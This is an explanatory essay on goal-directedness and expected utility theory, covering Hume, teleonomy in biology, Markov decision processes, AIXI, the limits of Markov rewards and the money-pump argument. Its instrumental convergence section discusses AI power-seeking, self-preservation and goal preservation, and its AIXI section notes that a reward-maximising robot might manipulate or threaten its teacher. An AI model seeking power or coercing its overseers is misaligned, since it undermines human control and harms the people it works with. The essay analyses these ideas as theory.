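# Goal-directedness and the limits of utility maximisation as a model of agency

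## Goals, optimisers and utility functions

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system organises its behaviour around reaching some goal. The concept is used in philosophy, biology, economics and computer science, and people apply it to themselves, animals, firms, software and heating systems. Decision theorists, who study how a rational agent should choose, usually model goal pursuit as the maximisation of expected utility. The agent assigns a number to each possible outcome of its actions, weights the numbers by how likely the outcomes are, and takes the action with the highest weighted average. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) adopted this model and based much of their work on it. Critics object that it covers only the choice of means, and that an agent in the full sense also asks whether its end is worth pursuing.

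A thermostat, a chess program and a person choosing a career all have goals in some sense, but they differ in who set the goal and what they can do about it. A thermostat compares a sensor reading with a set temperature and switches the heating on when the reading falls too low. Its goal, if it has one, is to keep the room at 20 degrees. The householder chose that temperature, and nothing inside the device can represent the possibility that 18 would be good enough.

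Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched a vast number of possible move sequences for ones that led towards a win. Its programmers gave it the goal of winning. It was far more capable than a thermostat, but no closer to asking whether winning at chess is worthwhile. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) observes that chess computers differ widely in strength but all have the same goal.

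When someone wants to become a surgeon, it is harder to say who or what set that goal. Her parents may have influenced it, or she may want to be admired. But she can ask whether she should want to be a surgeon, and she may decide that she shouldn't. Müller and Cannon think this holds even for people with odd upbringings. In their view, a person whose parents raised her to count grains of sand could reconsider and stop.

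### The basic terms

An optimiser is a system that selects actions or plans by how well they score on some objective, such as a reward function, a utility function or an instruction. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each situation. "Heat below 20 degrees, otherwise off" is a complete policy for a thermostat. Chess has far too many positions for anyone to list a move for each, so a program has to work out its move when the position comes up. Policies can include probabilities because a rational player may have to act at random against an opponent who is trying to guess the next move.

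A final goal is pursued for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is pursued because it helps to reach another goal. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume describes a merchant who wants to know the sum total of his accounts with somebody only because he wants to know what amount will pay his debt. If he learned that the debt did not exist, he would no longer want to add up the figures. A fair test of whether a goal is instrumental is whether the agent would drop it if they stopped believing that it helped to reach another goal.

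It is not always obvious where a chain of goals ends. A cheetah's goal can be described equally well as catching prey or as producing offspring. Bourrat and Barron (2026) use this example in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* to show that goals are relative to a time horizon.

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that higher numbers mark preferred outcomes. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

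EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

Here a is the option, o ranges over its possible outcomes, p(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent takes a, and u(o) is the utility of o.

Suppose the would-be surgeon assigns a utility of 100 to qualifying as a surgeon and 20 to dropping out halfway, and puts her chance of qualifying at 0.3. Her alternative is physiotherapy, where she assigns 60 to qualifying and 10 to failing, and has a 0.9 chance of success. The expected utility of surgery is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44, and that of physiotherapy is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 10 = 55, so an expected utility maximiser would train as a physiotherapist. Doubling every utility, or adding ten to each, would not change the choice, because only the relative sizes of the differences between utilities matter. But if she cared more about surgery, and raised the 100 to anything above about 137, surgery would have the higher expected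 utility. She has to supply the utilities before the calculation can be done, and it can't show whether she should care that much about surgery.

The expected utility formula developed over centuries. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) traces its weighted average to the seventeenth-century theologian Antoine Arnauld. Daniel Bernoulli then averaged an internal quantity he called utility instead of money, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later derived the whole formula from axioms about preference.

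### Where an objective comes from

The most direct way to give a system an objective is to write it down. The designer of a route-finding program supplies a cost function, such as minutes of driving, and a test for whether the car has arrived, and the program looks for the quickest sequence of turns that passes the test. The designer can also leave part of the objective for the user to supply as an instruction, such as by typing a destination or asking a language model (a system trained to predict and produce text) to plan a holiday.

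Training is less direct than either. In reinforcement learning, the programmer supplies a reward function, which scores what happens, and a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. Training is meant to produce a policy, learned by trial and error, with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. The programmer controls the score, but this does not settle what the system ends up aiming at, if anything. It may have picked up some other tendency that happened to earn good scores during training, much as an ant can help to run a colony without understanding what a colony is. Language models combine these routes, since training inclines them to do what users ask and a user then gives them a particular task.

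In all these cases, the objective is externally specified because a designer, a user or a training process set it, and the system pursuing it did not choose it. This does not cleanly separate machines from people, who also have goals they did not choose. Hume describes instincts "originally implanted in our natures", including the love of life and kindness to children. The surgeon's ambition also came mostly from events she did not choose. If "external" only meant "has causes that the agent did not choose", every human goal would be external.

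Some cases fall in between. In *The Idea of Teleology*, the biologist Ernst Mayr (1992) gives the example of a young gosling, which inherits a tendency to follow a parent but learns from early experience whom to follow. So it makes more sense to ask how much of a goal the system can alter, and by what process, than whether the goal came from outside. A thermostat's goal is very easy to change, but somebody else has to turn the dial. In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) attribute intelligence and agency widely. Yet their list of 26 characteristics associated with intelligence begins with persistence and includes an agent that "chooses its own goals" only at number 25, under metacognition, the ability to think about one's own thinking.

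### Hume's view of reason and Russell's standard model

Hume thought that no one can reason their way to a new final goal. He wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

Hume says that reason traces relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and discovers causes and effects. Neither activity moves anyone to act unless they already care about something. A merchant cares about his arithmetic because he cares about his debts, and we would not care that one thing causes another if we were indifferent to both. Since reason alone cannot motivate action, Hume infers that it cannot oppose a passion; only a contrary passion can. He also argues that a passion cannot be false in the way a belief can, because a belief represents the world and may get it wrong, while being angry doesn't represent anything, any more than being thirsty or over five feet tall does.

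Hume holds that a passion can be unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or if it leads someone to choose means that won't produce the end. Even then, the fault lies in the judgement rather than the passion. Where there is no such mistake, he thinks it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.

Hume's theory gives reason a larger role than the slogan suggests. He allows that a longing for some fruit stops as soon as one learns that it tastes bad. If the would-be surgeon loses interest when she learns what the hours are like, he can attribute that to reason correcting her beliefs. He can also explain why reason alone sometimes seems to have settled an end, since certain passions are so calm that people mistake them for reasoning. But he denies that reasoning has any further role in determining what she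 finally wants once she has her facts and her means right, and much of the criticism of the utility model amounts to disputing that claim.

He comes close to utility theory but is less strict. He also says that it is no more contrary to reason to prefer what one acknowledges to be one's own lesser good to one's greater good. Utility theorists let an agent want anything, but they require its preferences to be consistent, so an agent who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C.

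AI inherited this division between ends and means. Russell traces it further back than Hume, to Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means and not about ends. He writes that as the field took shape in the 1940s and 1950s, researchers settled on rationality as their notion of intelligence, so that a machine is more intelligent the better its choices can be expected to achieve its objectives. Russell calls this approach the standard model, and Müller and Cannon quote his summary from his 2019 book: "we build optimising machines, we feed objectives into them, and off they go". The model extends well beyond AI. Control theorists minimise cost functions, statisticians minimise expected loss, and economists maximise the utility of individuals.

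Russell himself criticises the standard model, but his complaint is that people are bad at specifying objectives. He thinks a highly competent machine with a slightly wrong objective is enough to cause a catastrophe, even if it never forms goals of its own. His remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about the true objective and therefore defer to people. This would be a large change, but it does not address the other objection, because these machines would have reason to find out what people want but no more reason than the old kind to ask whether it is worth having.

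Müller and Cannon come closer to that objection. They point out that in the standard model the objective stays the same however good the system becomes at reaching it. They call this skill instrumental intelligence, meaning the ability to find means to a given goal without assessing the goal.

### Goal talk in biology

The discussion so far uses the word "goal" for both a thermostat and a surgeon, but it may not be literally true of both. Biologists and philosophers have had the same debate about organisms. Physics explains events without purposes, yet salmon seem to have one when they swim back to the stream where they hatched. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" for the apparent purposiveness of living things. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) explains that the aim was to keep that kind of purpose while dropping the idea that evolution itself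 follows a plan. The term did not settle much, and *Teleonomy* (Dresow and Love, 2023) describes how it failed.

Mayr treated goal-directedness as real and explained it in material terms. He called a process teleonomic if its goal-directedness comes from a program, meaning coded information, chiefly in DNA, that exists before the process begins. Because the program comes first, this explanation doesn't require the future to cause the present. No program guides a river to the sea or a falling stone to the ground, so they have end points but not goals.

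The philosopher Ernest Nagel preferred to look at how the whole system behaves. A goal-directed system can reach its goal from different starting points and by different paths, and it compensates for disturbances, as the human body does when it keeps the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent. Nagel objected to Mayr's view, arguing that the knee-jerk reflex is programmed but has no goal. Mayr replied that some reflexes clearly serve a purpose, such as the blink that protects the eye, and that the knee-jerk is probably just an irrelevant property of certain nerves. This reply seems to concede Nagel's point, unless the knee-jerk isn't programmed.

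Without a further condition, Nagel's account would count a marble in a bowl as goal-directed, since the marble comes to rest at the bottom from any starting point and returns there after a nudge. To exclude such cases, Nagel required the variables involved to be independent of one another as far as known laws go. Okasha finds this condition obscure and thinks no version of the approach has succeeded. The approach also has difficulty with the salmon whose stream has dried up, since the fish is still heading for a place that is no longer there.

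Okasha does not return to Mayr's idea of the genome as a program, because genes respond to their surroundings too much for it to be one in more than a metaphorical sense. He suggests that goal-directed processes may share an inner state that represents the goal and helps to cause the behaviour. If they share nothing of the kind, people are projecting goals onto nature. Nagel had allowed for this possibility in 1961, when he called it an open question whether the line between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis (quoted in Suppes 2012, *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*).

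People certainly do project goals onto animals. Experiments show that Portia spiders make detours to reach their prey by following a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view, though they look as if they had planned the route. Okasha nevertheless thinks that some animals probably do act on inner representations of goals. He also defends treating an organism *as if* it had a goal in evolutionary explanations, provided that its traits serve the same goal. An ant that carries a certain liver fluke doesn't meet this condition, because it forages for its own good by day but climbs a blade of grass every evening for the good of the parasite, which needs a sheep to eat the ant.

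Researchers still disagree about what counts as having a goal. Levin and Resnik hold that a goal exists wherever the tools of goal-based sciences, such as control theory, give good prediction and control, and they accept that a home thermostat is an agent. (This is close to Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which justifies talk of goals by how well it predicts.) Bourrat and Barron, who confine themselves to biology, set a stricter condition. A system is a candidate for having goals only if it could keep itself going and reproduce after being moved elsewhere in its normal environment. Most whole organisms and many insect colonies meet this condition. Genes and hearts do not, although "the heart is for pumping blood" remains a handy summary. Bourrat and Barron warn that such summaries can mislead. For example, biologists once held that worker bees exist to serve the queen, and so missed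 how much the workers control her.

The study of optimisers needs only a modest definition of "goal". A chess program has the goal of winning if that objective explains and predicts its moves, whatever else may be true of the program. This definition leaves open how well the utility model describes the way people and machines pursue goals, and whether the model omits a part of agency, namely judging whether a goal is worth pursuing.

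## How an optimiser pursues the objective it is given

An optimiser that plans ahead has a model of the world, which is a rule for predicting what will follow from an action in a given situation. It predicts the outcomes of each available action, scores them against its objective, and takes the action with the best score. Then it observes what actually happened, updates its estimate of its situation, and repeats the process. For example, a route-finding program scores routes by travel time, and Deep Blue scored chess positions. The program uses its objective in the scoring step, so a programmer can often replace the objective without changing the rest of the program.

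### Markov decision processes and the Bellman equation

Researchers usually state such problems as Markov decision processes, or MDPs. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, define an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Whether a problem is Markov depends on what one counts as the state. A chess program, for example, has to store whether the king has moved as well as where the pieces are, because a king that has moved can't castle.

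The value of a state, V(s), is the highest expected sum of discounted rewards that the agent can get from there on. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

Here s is the current state, a is an action, and R(s, a) is the reward for taking that action in that state. The symbol s′ ranges over the possible next states, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of each, and γ is the discount factor. The sum has the same form as the expected utility formula, with the value of the next state in place of utility. "Max over a" means the agent takes the action that makes the bracket largest.

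The equation looks circular because it defines values in terms of other values. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a standard solution called value iteration. The method starts with any guess about the values, calculates the right-hand side for every state, uses the results as the next guess, and repeats. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge on the true values.

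A robot in a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, can step left or right. It gets a reward of 1 for entering cell 4, where the run ends, and 0 for anything else. The discount factor is 0.9. Cell 3 has a value of 1 because the robot can get the reward in one step. From cell 2, the best move gives no immediate reward but takes the robot to cell 3, so cell 2 has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Cell 1 has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. To choose a move in cell 2, the robot compares 0.9 for going right with 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 for going left, and goes right. Once it has the value of each move, it can reach cell 4 by always choosing the move with the higher value, without any other information about where the goal is.

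The robot can also learn without having a model in advance. Murphy works through a similar example with Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each state and corrects an entry whenever the agent tries that action. In the first run, the learner wanders until it happens to reach the goal, and only the final step gets a value, which is 1. In the second run the step before it gets 0.9, and in the third the step before that gets 0.81. Trial and error therefore produces the same numbers as planning, and in both cases value spreads backwards from the goal.

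If we move the reward to cell 1, the values become 1 in cell 2, 0.9 in cell 3 and 0.81 in cell 4, and the robot walks left. The equation, the discount factor and the corridor stay the same, except that runs now end in cell 1. If there were also a fire in cell 1, the robot would walk into it just as efficiently, unless burning lowered the reward.

### How a key gets its value

In another version, the goal is back in cell 4, but there is a locked door between cells 3 and 4. The key is in cell 1, and the robot picks it up on arriving there. The state now has to record both the robot's position and whether it has the key. The reward function has no term for the key.

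| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the key | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Without the key | – | 0.729 | 0.656 |

The top row is the same as before, because a robot with the key can ignore the lock. Without the key, a robot in cell 2 has to go to cell 1 first, so its position is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. A robot in cell 3 is next to the goal but walks away from it, towards cell 1. The key is worth 0.344 to that robot, the difference between 1 and 0.656, and it would give up any smaller immediate reward to have the key at once.

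The key has that value only because the goal is behind the door. If the goal is moved to cell 3, on the near side, the two rows become identical and the key is worth nothing. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, describes this relation with Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity. Makers and users impose an end on an artefact, and certain conditions become necessary *if* the artefact is to reach that end.

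### Instrumental convergence and power

A master key would help a robot reach its goal behind any door in a building, so an observer who didn't know the goal could still guess that the robot would pick up the key. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that some instrumental goals are similarly useful to nearly all capable agents, a claim known as instrumental convergence. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) gives the usual examples: improving oneself, acquiring resources, staying in existence and keeping one's final goal. It also describes exceptions, particularly where other agents respond to an agent's goals. For example, an agent might find it easier to make deals if it changed its goals so that it always honoured contracts.

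Many later writers group these examples under the heading of power, and worry that a very capable AI system would seek power over people whatever its final goal was. The claim is about most possible goals, so testing it requires a definition of "most". Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, provides one by giving an expected utility maximiser a randomly generated utility function. He assumes very little about the random draw, requiring only that it favour no outcome in advance, give every region of possible utility functions some chance, and have zero probability of producing an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. A result counts only if it holds for every method of drawing that meets these conditions.

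Tarsney models agents as moving through decision trees, in which some branches depend on the agent's choices and others on chance. Each plan produces a lottery, a set of probabilities for the final outcomes. He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can bring about, and the results depend on how one compares these ranges.

In the simplest case, going left leaves open every lottery that going right does, and at least one more. Going left then can't be worse, since the agent's favourite lottery on the right is also available on the left. There is also always some utility function that ranks the additional lottery above everything on the right, and all the functions close enough to it do too, so a randomly drawn function has some chance of being one of them. A random agent is therefore more likely to go left than right. It isn't certain to go left, because many agents won't prefer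 the additional lottery to their favourite on the right, and will choose at random between two equally good options.

If going left widens the range of lotteries in every direction, the result is much stronger, and an agent with randomly chosen preferences goes left with probability 1. Whatever it wants, some lottery on the left shifts a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Money and computing power might come close to giving an agent this advantage.

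Tarsney thinks these two results support some of the familiar examples. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information can't narrow the range of available lotteries either, because the agent can always ignore it.

But real choices rarely look like this, because taking one option usually closes off others. Tarsney therefore tries comparing ranges by their size and shape, regardless of which outcomes they contain. If the larger range contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one with room to spare on every side, a random agent is more likely to choose the larger. If the copy fits without room on every side, the agent may be equally likely to choose either.

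Tarsney proves with a four-outcome example that no comparison of this kind can rank every pair of options. On the left, the agent can rule out one outcome of its choice and gets each of the other three with probability 1/3. On the right, it can raise one outcome of its choice to a probability of 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 0 for one outcome and 1 for the rest, expects a utility of 1 on the left and 5/6 on the right, so it goes left. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest, expects 1/3 on the left and 1/2 on the right, so it goes right. Which option gives more power depends on whether the agent needs to avoid the worst outcome or reach the best one, and an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals can't tell which it needs.

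Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the idea that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that it may not predict much. It predicts most for an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every expected utility maximiser would find such power attractive, unless it already expected to do very well or would have to give up too much in the attempt. The idea predicts much less in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life.

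The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has objected that if power just means the ability to pursue one's ends, it is trivial that power is useful. Tarsney's definitions partly avoid this objection because they don't refer to the agent's own ends, although he admits that the first two results are elementary. A more serious limitation is that nobody draws an AI system's goals at random, and Tarsney doesn't argue that training does anything similar. He also leaves out agents that dislike the act of seeking power. His results describe what to expect from an expected utility maximiser when one knows almost nothing about its goals, but developers usually know something about the goals of their systems.

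### Universal intelligence and AIXI

The corridor robot is good at one problem. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would cover any agent and any problem, and in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they proposed that it "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ ranges over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured by the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Every additional bit halves the weight, so simple environments count for most. Deep Blue scores very low on this measure, since it earns a high reward in chess and little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that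 only keeps a table of which actions have paid off.

They had to decide how the agent would know what its goal was. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would exclude agents that can't understand language. They chose a reward signal from the environment, and the agent's task is always to collect as much reward as possible. "So in a sense its goal is fixed," they write, but they think it is flexible in a broader sense, as when a trainer uses the same treats to teach a dog many tricks.

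AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the agent that gets the highest possible score on this measure. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its rule for choosing an action in one line. Without the indices on the sums, it is

aₖ = argmax Σ … max Σ [ rₖ + … + rₘ ] × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum covers programs q, each of which is a possible complete description of how the environment responds to actions. AIXI includes every program that fits its observations so far, with a weight that halves for each additional bit of the program's length ℓ(q). The square bracket contains the rewards from the present cycle k to the end of the agent's life at cycle m. The alternating maxima and sums mean that AIXI plans by choosing the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will also choose the best action after each later observation. *Universal Algorithmic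 Intelligence* describes the main idea as taking the Bellman equations and replacing the unknown environment with a generalised form of Ray Solomonoff's universal distribution, which is the source of the preference for short programs.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains the sense in which this is optimal. Other agents may do better in particular environments, but none has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with Solomonoff's weights. The choice of weights matters a great deal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports an extreme case, the "dogmatic prior", in which AIXI initially assigns a probability close to 1 to getting zero reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary policy. If that policy yields a reasonable reward, AIXI never departs from it and so never gets the evidence that would correct its belief.

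AIXI learns by discarding programs that don't match its observations, so it can revise its beliefs about anything in the environment, including which actions bring reward and who gives it. But it always chooses actions to maximise the total reward it expects, and no step in its rule could lead it to count rewards differently. Hutter imagines a robot that runs on AIXI and gets some of its reward from a teacher, and he notes that it might manipulate or threaten the teacher to get more. If the teacher rewarded the robot for criticising its own goals, it would presumably learn to do that very well too, as a way to get reward.

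### Limited computation and agents inside the world

AIXI is a mathematical definition that no computer can calculate exactly. Hutter reports that an approximation learned to play noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being told the rules, but approximating AIXI means giving up its guarantees. Exact calculation also quickly becomes impractical in ordinary MDPs. In the first corridor, the robot must choose between two actions in each of three cells, so there are 2³ = 8 deterministic policies. With a hundred such cells there would be about 10³⁰. Value iteration avoids checking every policy, but it has to visit every state, and chess has too many states for that.

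Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, argued in the 1950s that people and organisations can't maximise in this way and mostly don't try. Instead they satisfice, searching until they find an option that is good enough and then stopping. Someone selling a house might decide on £300,000 and take the first offer that reaches it. She may raise her target if offers come in easily and lower it if none come. Satisficing is a real departure from the utility model, even if the model counts the time and effort of searching. To maximise in that case, the seller would have to work out when another week of waiting stops being worth it, which can be harder than the original problem, and she has even less time for it. Satisficing is probably a better description of most human decisions, but it involves little questioning of ends. The seller can adjust how much money she will accept without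 thinking about whether she should be trying to get a high price.

The model also puts the agent outside the world. The agent sends out actions and receives observations and rewards, and nothing in the environment can interfere with its calculations. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is unrealistic for a robot, which is part of the world it acts on. A robot can damage its own processor, run out of power, or meet a copy of itself. AIXI considers only computable environments and is not itself computable, so none of the environments it considers contains a complete AIXI. Everitt and colleagues mention a related idealisation in probability theory, which assumes that an agent knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. Such an agent would never be uncertain about the fiftieth digit of π, whereas a real one might have to bet on it before calculating it.

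### Objectives that a reward cannot express

Even with unlimited computation, an optimiser can only pursue an objective that somebody can state in the form it requires. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) tests this with a thought experiment. Alice wants a learning agent, Bob, to do a task, but she can only communicate it by choosing rewards. Her reward function must be Markov, meaning it can depend on the present state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on anything earlier.

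Alice can't express some simple tasks. Suppose Bob alternates between two rooms, left and right, and can play one of two tunes in each. Alice wants a different tune in each room and doesn't mind which goes where. Two of Bob's four policies are therefore acceptable, and she needs a reward function under which exactly those two are optimal.

Let the rewards in the left room be a for the first tune and b for the second, and in the right room c and d. If Bob starts on the left, then up to a constant factor his four policies are worth:

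- first tune on the left, second on the right: a + γd
- second tune on the left, first on the right: b + γc
- first tune in both rooms: a + γc
- second tune in both rooms: b + γd

The first two values add up to a + b + γ(c + d), and so do the last two. If both acceptable policies were better than both of the others, their values would have a larger sum, so no Markov reward makes exactly those two policies optimal. Abel and colleagues prove this by a more general argument. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then each tune is an optimal choice in each room, and any combination of optimal choices is also optimal. The same problem arises if Alice wants a robot on a grid always to move in the same direction, no matter which. Rewards that make both "always left" and "always up" optimal also make a zigzag of left and up moves optimal.

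Abel and colleagues found such tasks under nearly all the conditions they tried. They drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether any reward function could pick out each set. The less alike the acceptable policies were, the more often no reward function could. They also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward function whenever one exists and reports when there is none.

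Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identified exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as preferences between possible histories, or between gambles over histories, held by either the agent or its designer. They prove that a suitable reward exists if and only if these preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for expected utility. Those four are enough to define a reward equal to the change at each step in the utility of the agent's whole history, but calculating it requires remembering that history. The fifth axiom removes the need for memory. It requires that adding the same experience to the beginning of two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor from 0 to 1, so an earlier experience can weaken the preference but can't reverse it.

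Alice's preferences do reverse depending on which tune Bob played last. If he has just played the first tune on the left, she wants the second on the right, and if he has just played the second, she wants the first. Bob therefore needs some memory. If the state includes the last tune he played, a reward of 1 for playing a different one expresses her task perfectly. This is the same fix as storing the right to castle in chess, and it suggests that the two-room proof establishes a limit on rewards without memory, not on numerical objectives in general.

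Memory does not help with every goal. Imagine a taxi firm that wants as many fares as possible, provided that its cars are not late on average. Plan A brings one fare and is exactly on time. Plan B brings three fares but is a minute late, so the firm prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the firm's chosen plan is replaced by a trip that brings no fares and arrives a minute early. Plan B then averages one and a half fares and no lateness, while plan A averages half a fare, so the firm prefers B. This breaks independence, one of the original four axioms, under which mixing the same alternative into both options must not change the preference between them. Bowling and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that objectives with constraints can fall outside the reward hypothesis. Firms and governments set limits like this all the time, although one could argue that the firm's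 preferences are unreasonable and that it should decide how many fares a minute of lateness is worth.

Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic because they require a reward function to do more than make the right policy optimal. They agree that some reward function can do that if the task is just a single deterministic policy that depends only on the present state. But training in a complicated environment rarely finds the best policy, so they want the reward to rank all the other policies correctly too. By this standard, one reward can replace several only if the designer is willing to add them up with fixed weights. It can't make the agent raise whichever of two scores is lower. It also usually can't express caution, such as preferring a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, or a requirement that something remain possible, such as "you should always be *able* to return to the start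 state".

A single number also forces a ranking on every pair of options. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a designer who accepts the reward hypothesis has to rule out incomparable goals. Bowling and colleagues' first axiom, completeness, has the same effect. It allows someone to be indifferent between an apple and a banana, but doesn't allow the two to be incomparable. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as values that some philosophers think can't be compared. A designer who can't rank the two can still give each a number, but the machine will then trade one for the other at a rate the designer never accepted.

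## Must a capable agent maximise expected utility?

The corridor robot maximises expected reward because its programmer gave it a method for doing so. Many writers on AI have argued that any sufficiently capable agent will behave like an expected utility maximiser, whatever method it uses, because an agent that chooses in any other way will sometimes needlessly give up things it wants. If they are right, the utility model covers every highly capable agent, including those nobody has built yet, and results like Tarsney's about power apply to all of them. Otherwise, maximising expected utility is only one way for an agent to be capable.

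### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The argument leans on a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a certain outcome counts as a lottery with only one possible result. "X ≽ Y" means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and "X ≻ Y" means that it strictly prefers X. The lottery pX + (1 − p)Y gives X with probability p and Y otherwise. There are four axioms:

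- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both. The agent can rank any two lotteries, if only as a tie.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z, for any Z and any p strictly between 0 and 1. The taxi firm broke this axiom when the coin toss reversed its preference.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some p and q strictly between 0 and 1 make pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z. A good enough chance of the best option is worth risking the worst one for, and a poor enough chance isn't.

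An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u for which X ≽ Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least as high as that of Y.

We derive an agent's utilities from the gambles it would accept. Suppose Ana would most like to spend a free week in Iceland (A), then in Cornwall (B), and least of all at home (C). The scale is arbitrary, so we can set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. To find u(B), we offer her a choice between Cornwall for certain and a gamble between Iceland and staying at home, and vary the odds until she likes both options equally. If this happens when the chance of Iceland is 0.7, then u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

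We can now predict choices that nobody has offered her. An even chance of Cornwall or home has an expected utility of 0.35, so she should exchange it for a 0.4 chance of Iceland. This prediction relies on the independence axiom: because Cornwall is as good to her as a 0.7 chance of Iceland, an even chance of Cornwall must be as good as a 0.35 chance of Iceland. If she refuses the exchange, she has broken one of the axioms, and no utility function fits all her choices.

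The theorem does not imply that people or machines satisfy the axioms, or that an agent who satisfies them calculates anything. Ana may never have heard of utility, and the 0.7 is our summary of her preferences rather than a number she consults. The theorem also does not establish any penalty for breaking the axioms, although writers on AI often cite it as if it did.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as they are in roulette. In 1954 Leonard Savage proved a similar theorem that derives both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. His theorem therefore also covers bets on horses, where people have to judge the chances themselves.

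### The argument from exploitation

Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, applied the theorem to systems that can improve themselves. He argued that they will converge on an architecture that comes from von Neumann's work in economics. In his account, a system whose preferences cannot be represented by a utility function has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources and get nothing in return. A system that can rewrite itself would presumably remove them. One of Omohundro's key assumptions, according to *AI prediction case study 5*, is that AIs will want to re-express their goals as a utility function.

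Eliezer Yudkowsky and others developed the idea into what is now called the coherence argument. Its first premise is that an agent which does not act as an expected utility maximiser can be led into what is, by its own standards, a sure loss. The second is that highly capable agents will avoid such losses. It follows that highly capable agents will act as expected utility maximisers.

The usual support for the first premise is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent paying for something it could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson sets the classic example in a dean's office in 1955. A candidate holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, since each time the higher rank is worth a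 slightly lower salary. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is a lot of money. The dean then makes three offers:

- She pays $20 to swap A for C.
- She pays $20 to swap C for B.
- She pays $20 to swap B for A.

She now has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean is ready to begin again.

A candidate who knew the dean's plan could protect herself by reasoning backwards. She would see that she would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would mean ending up with A and paying $60 in all. She would rather have C and pay $20, so she would refuse the second offer. She would end up with a job she likes better than her first one, and nobody would have exploited her.

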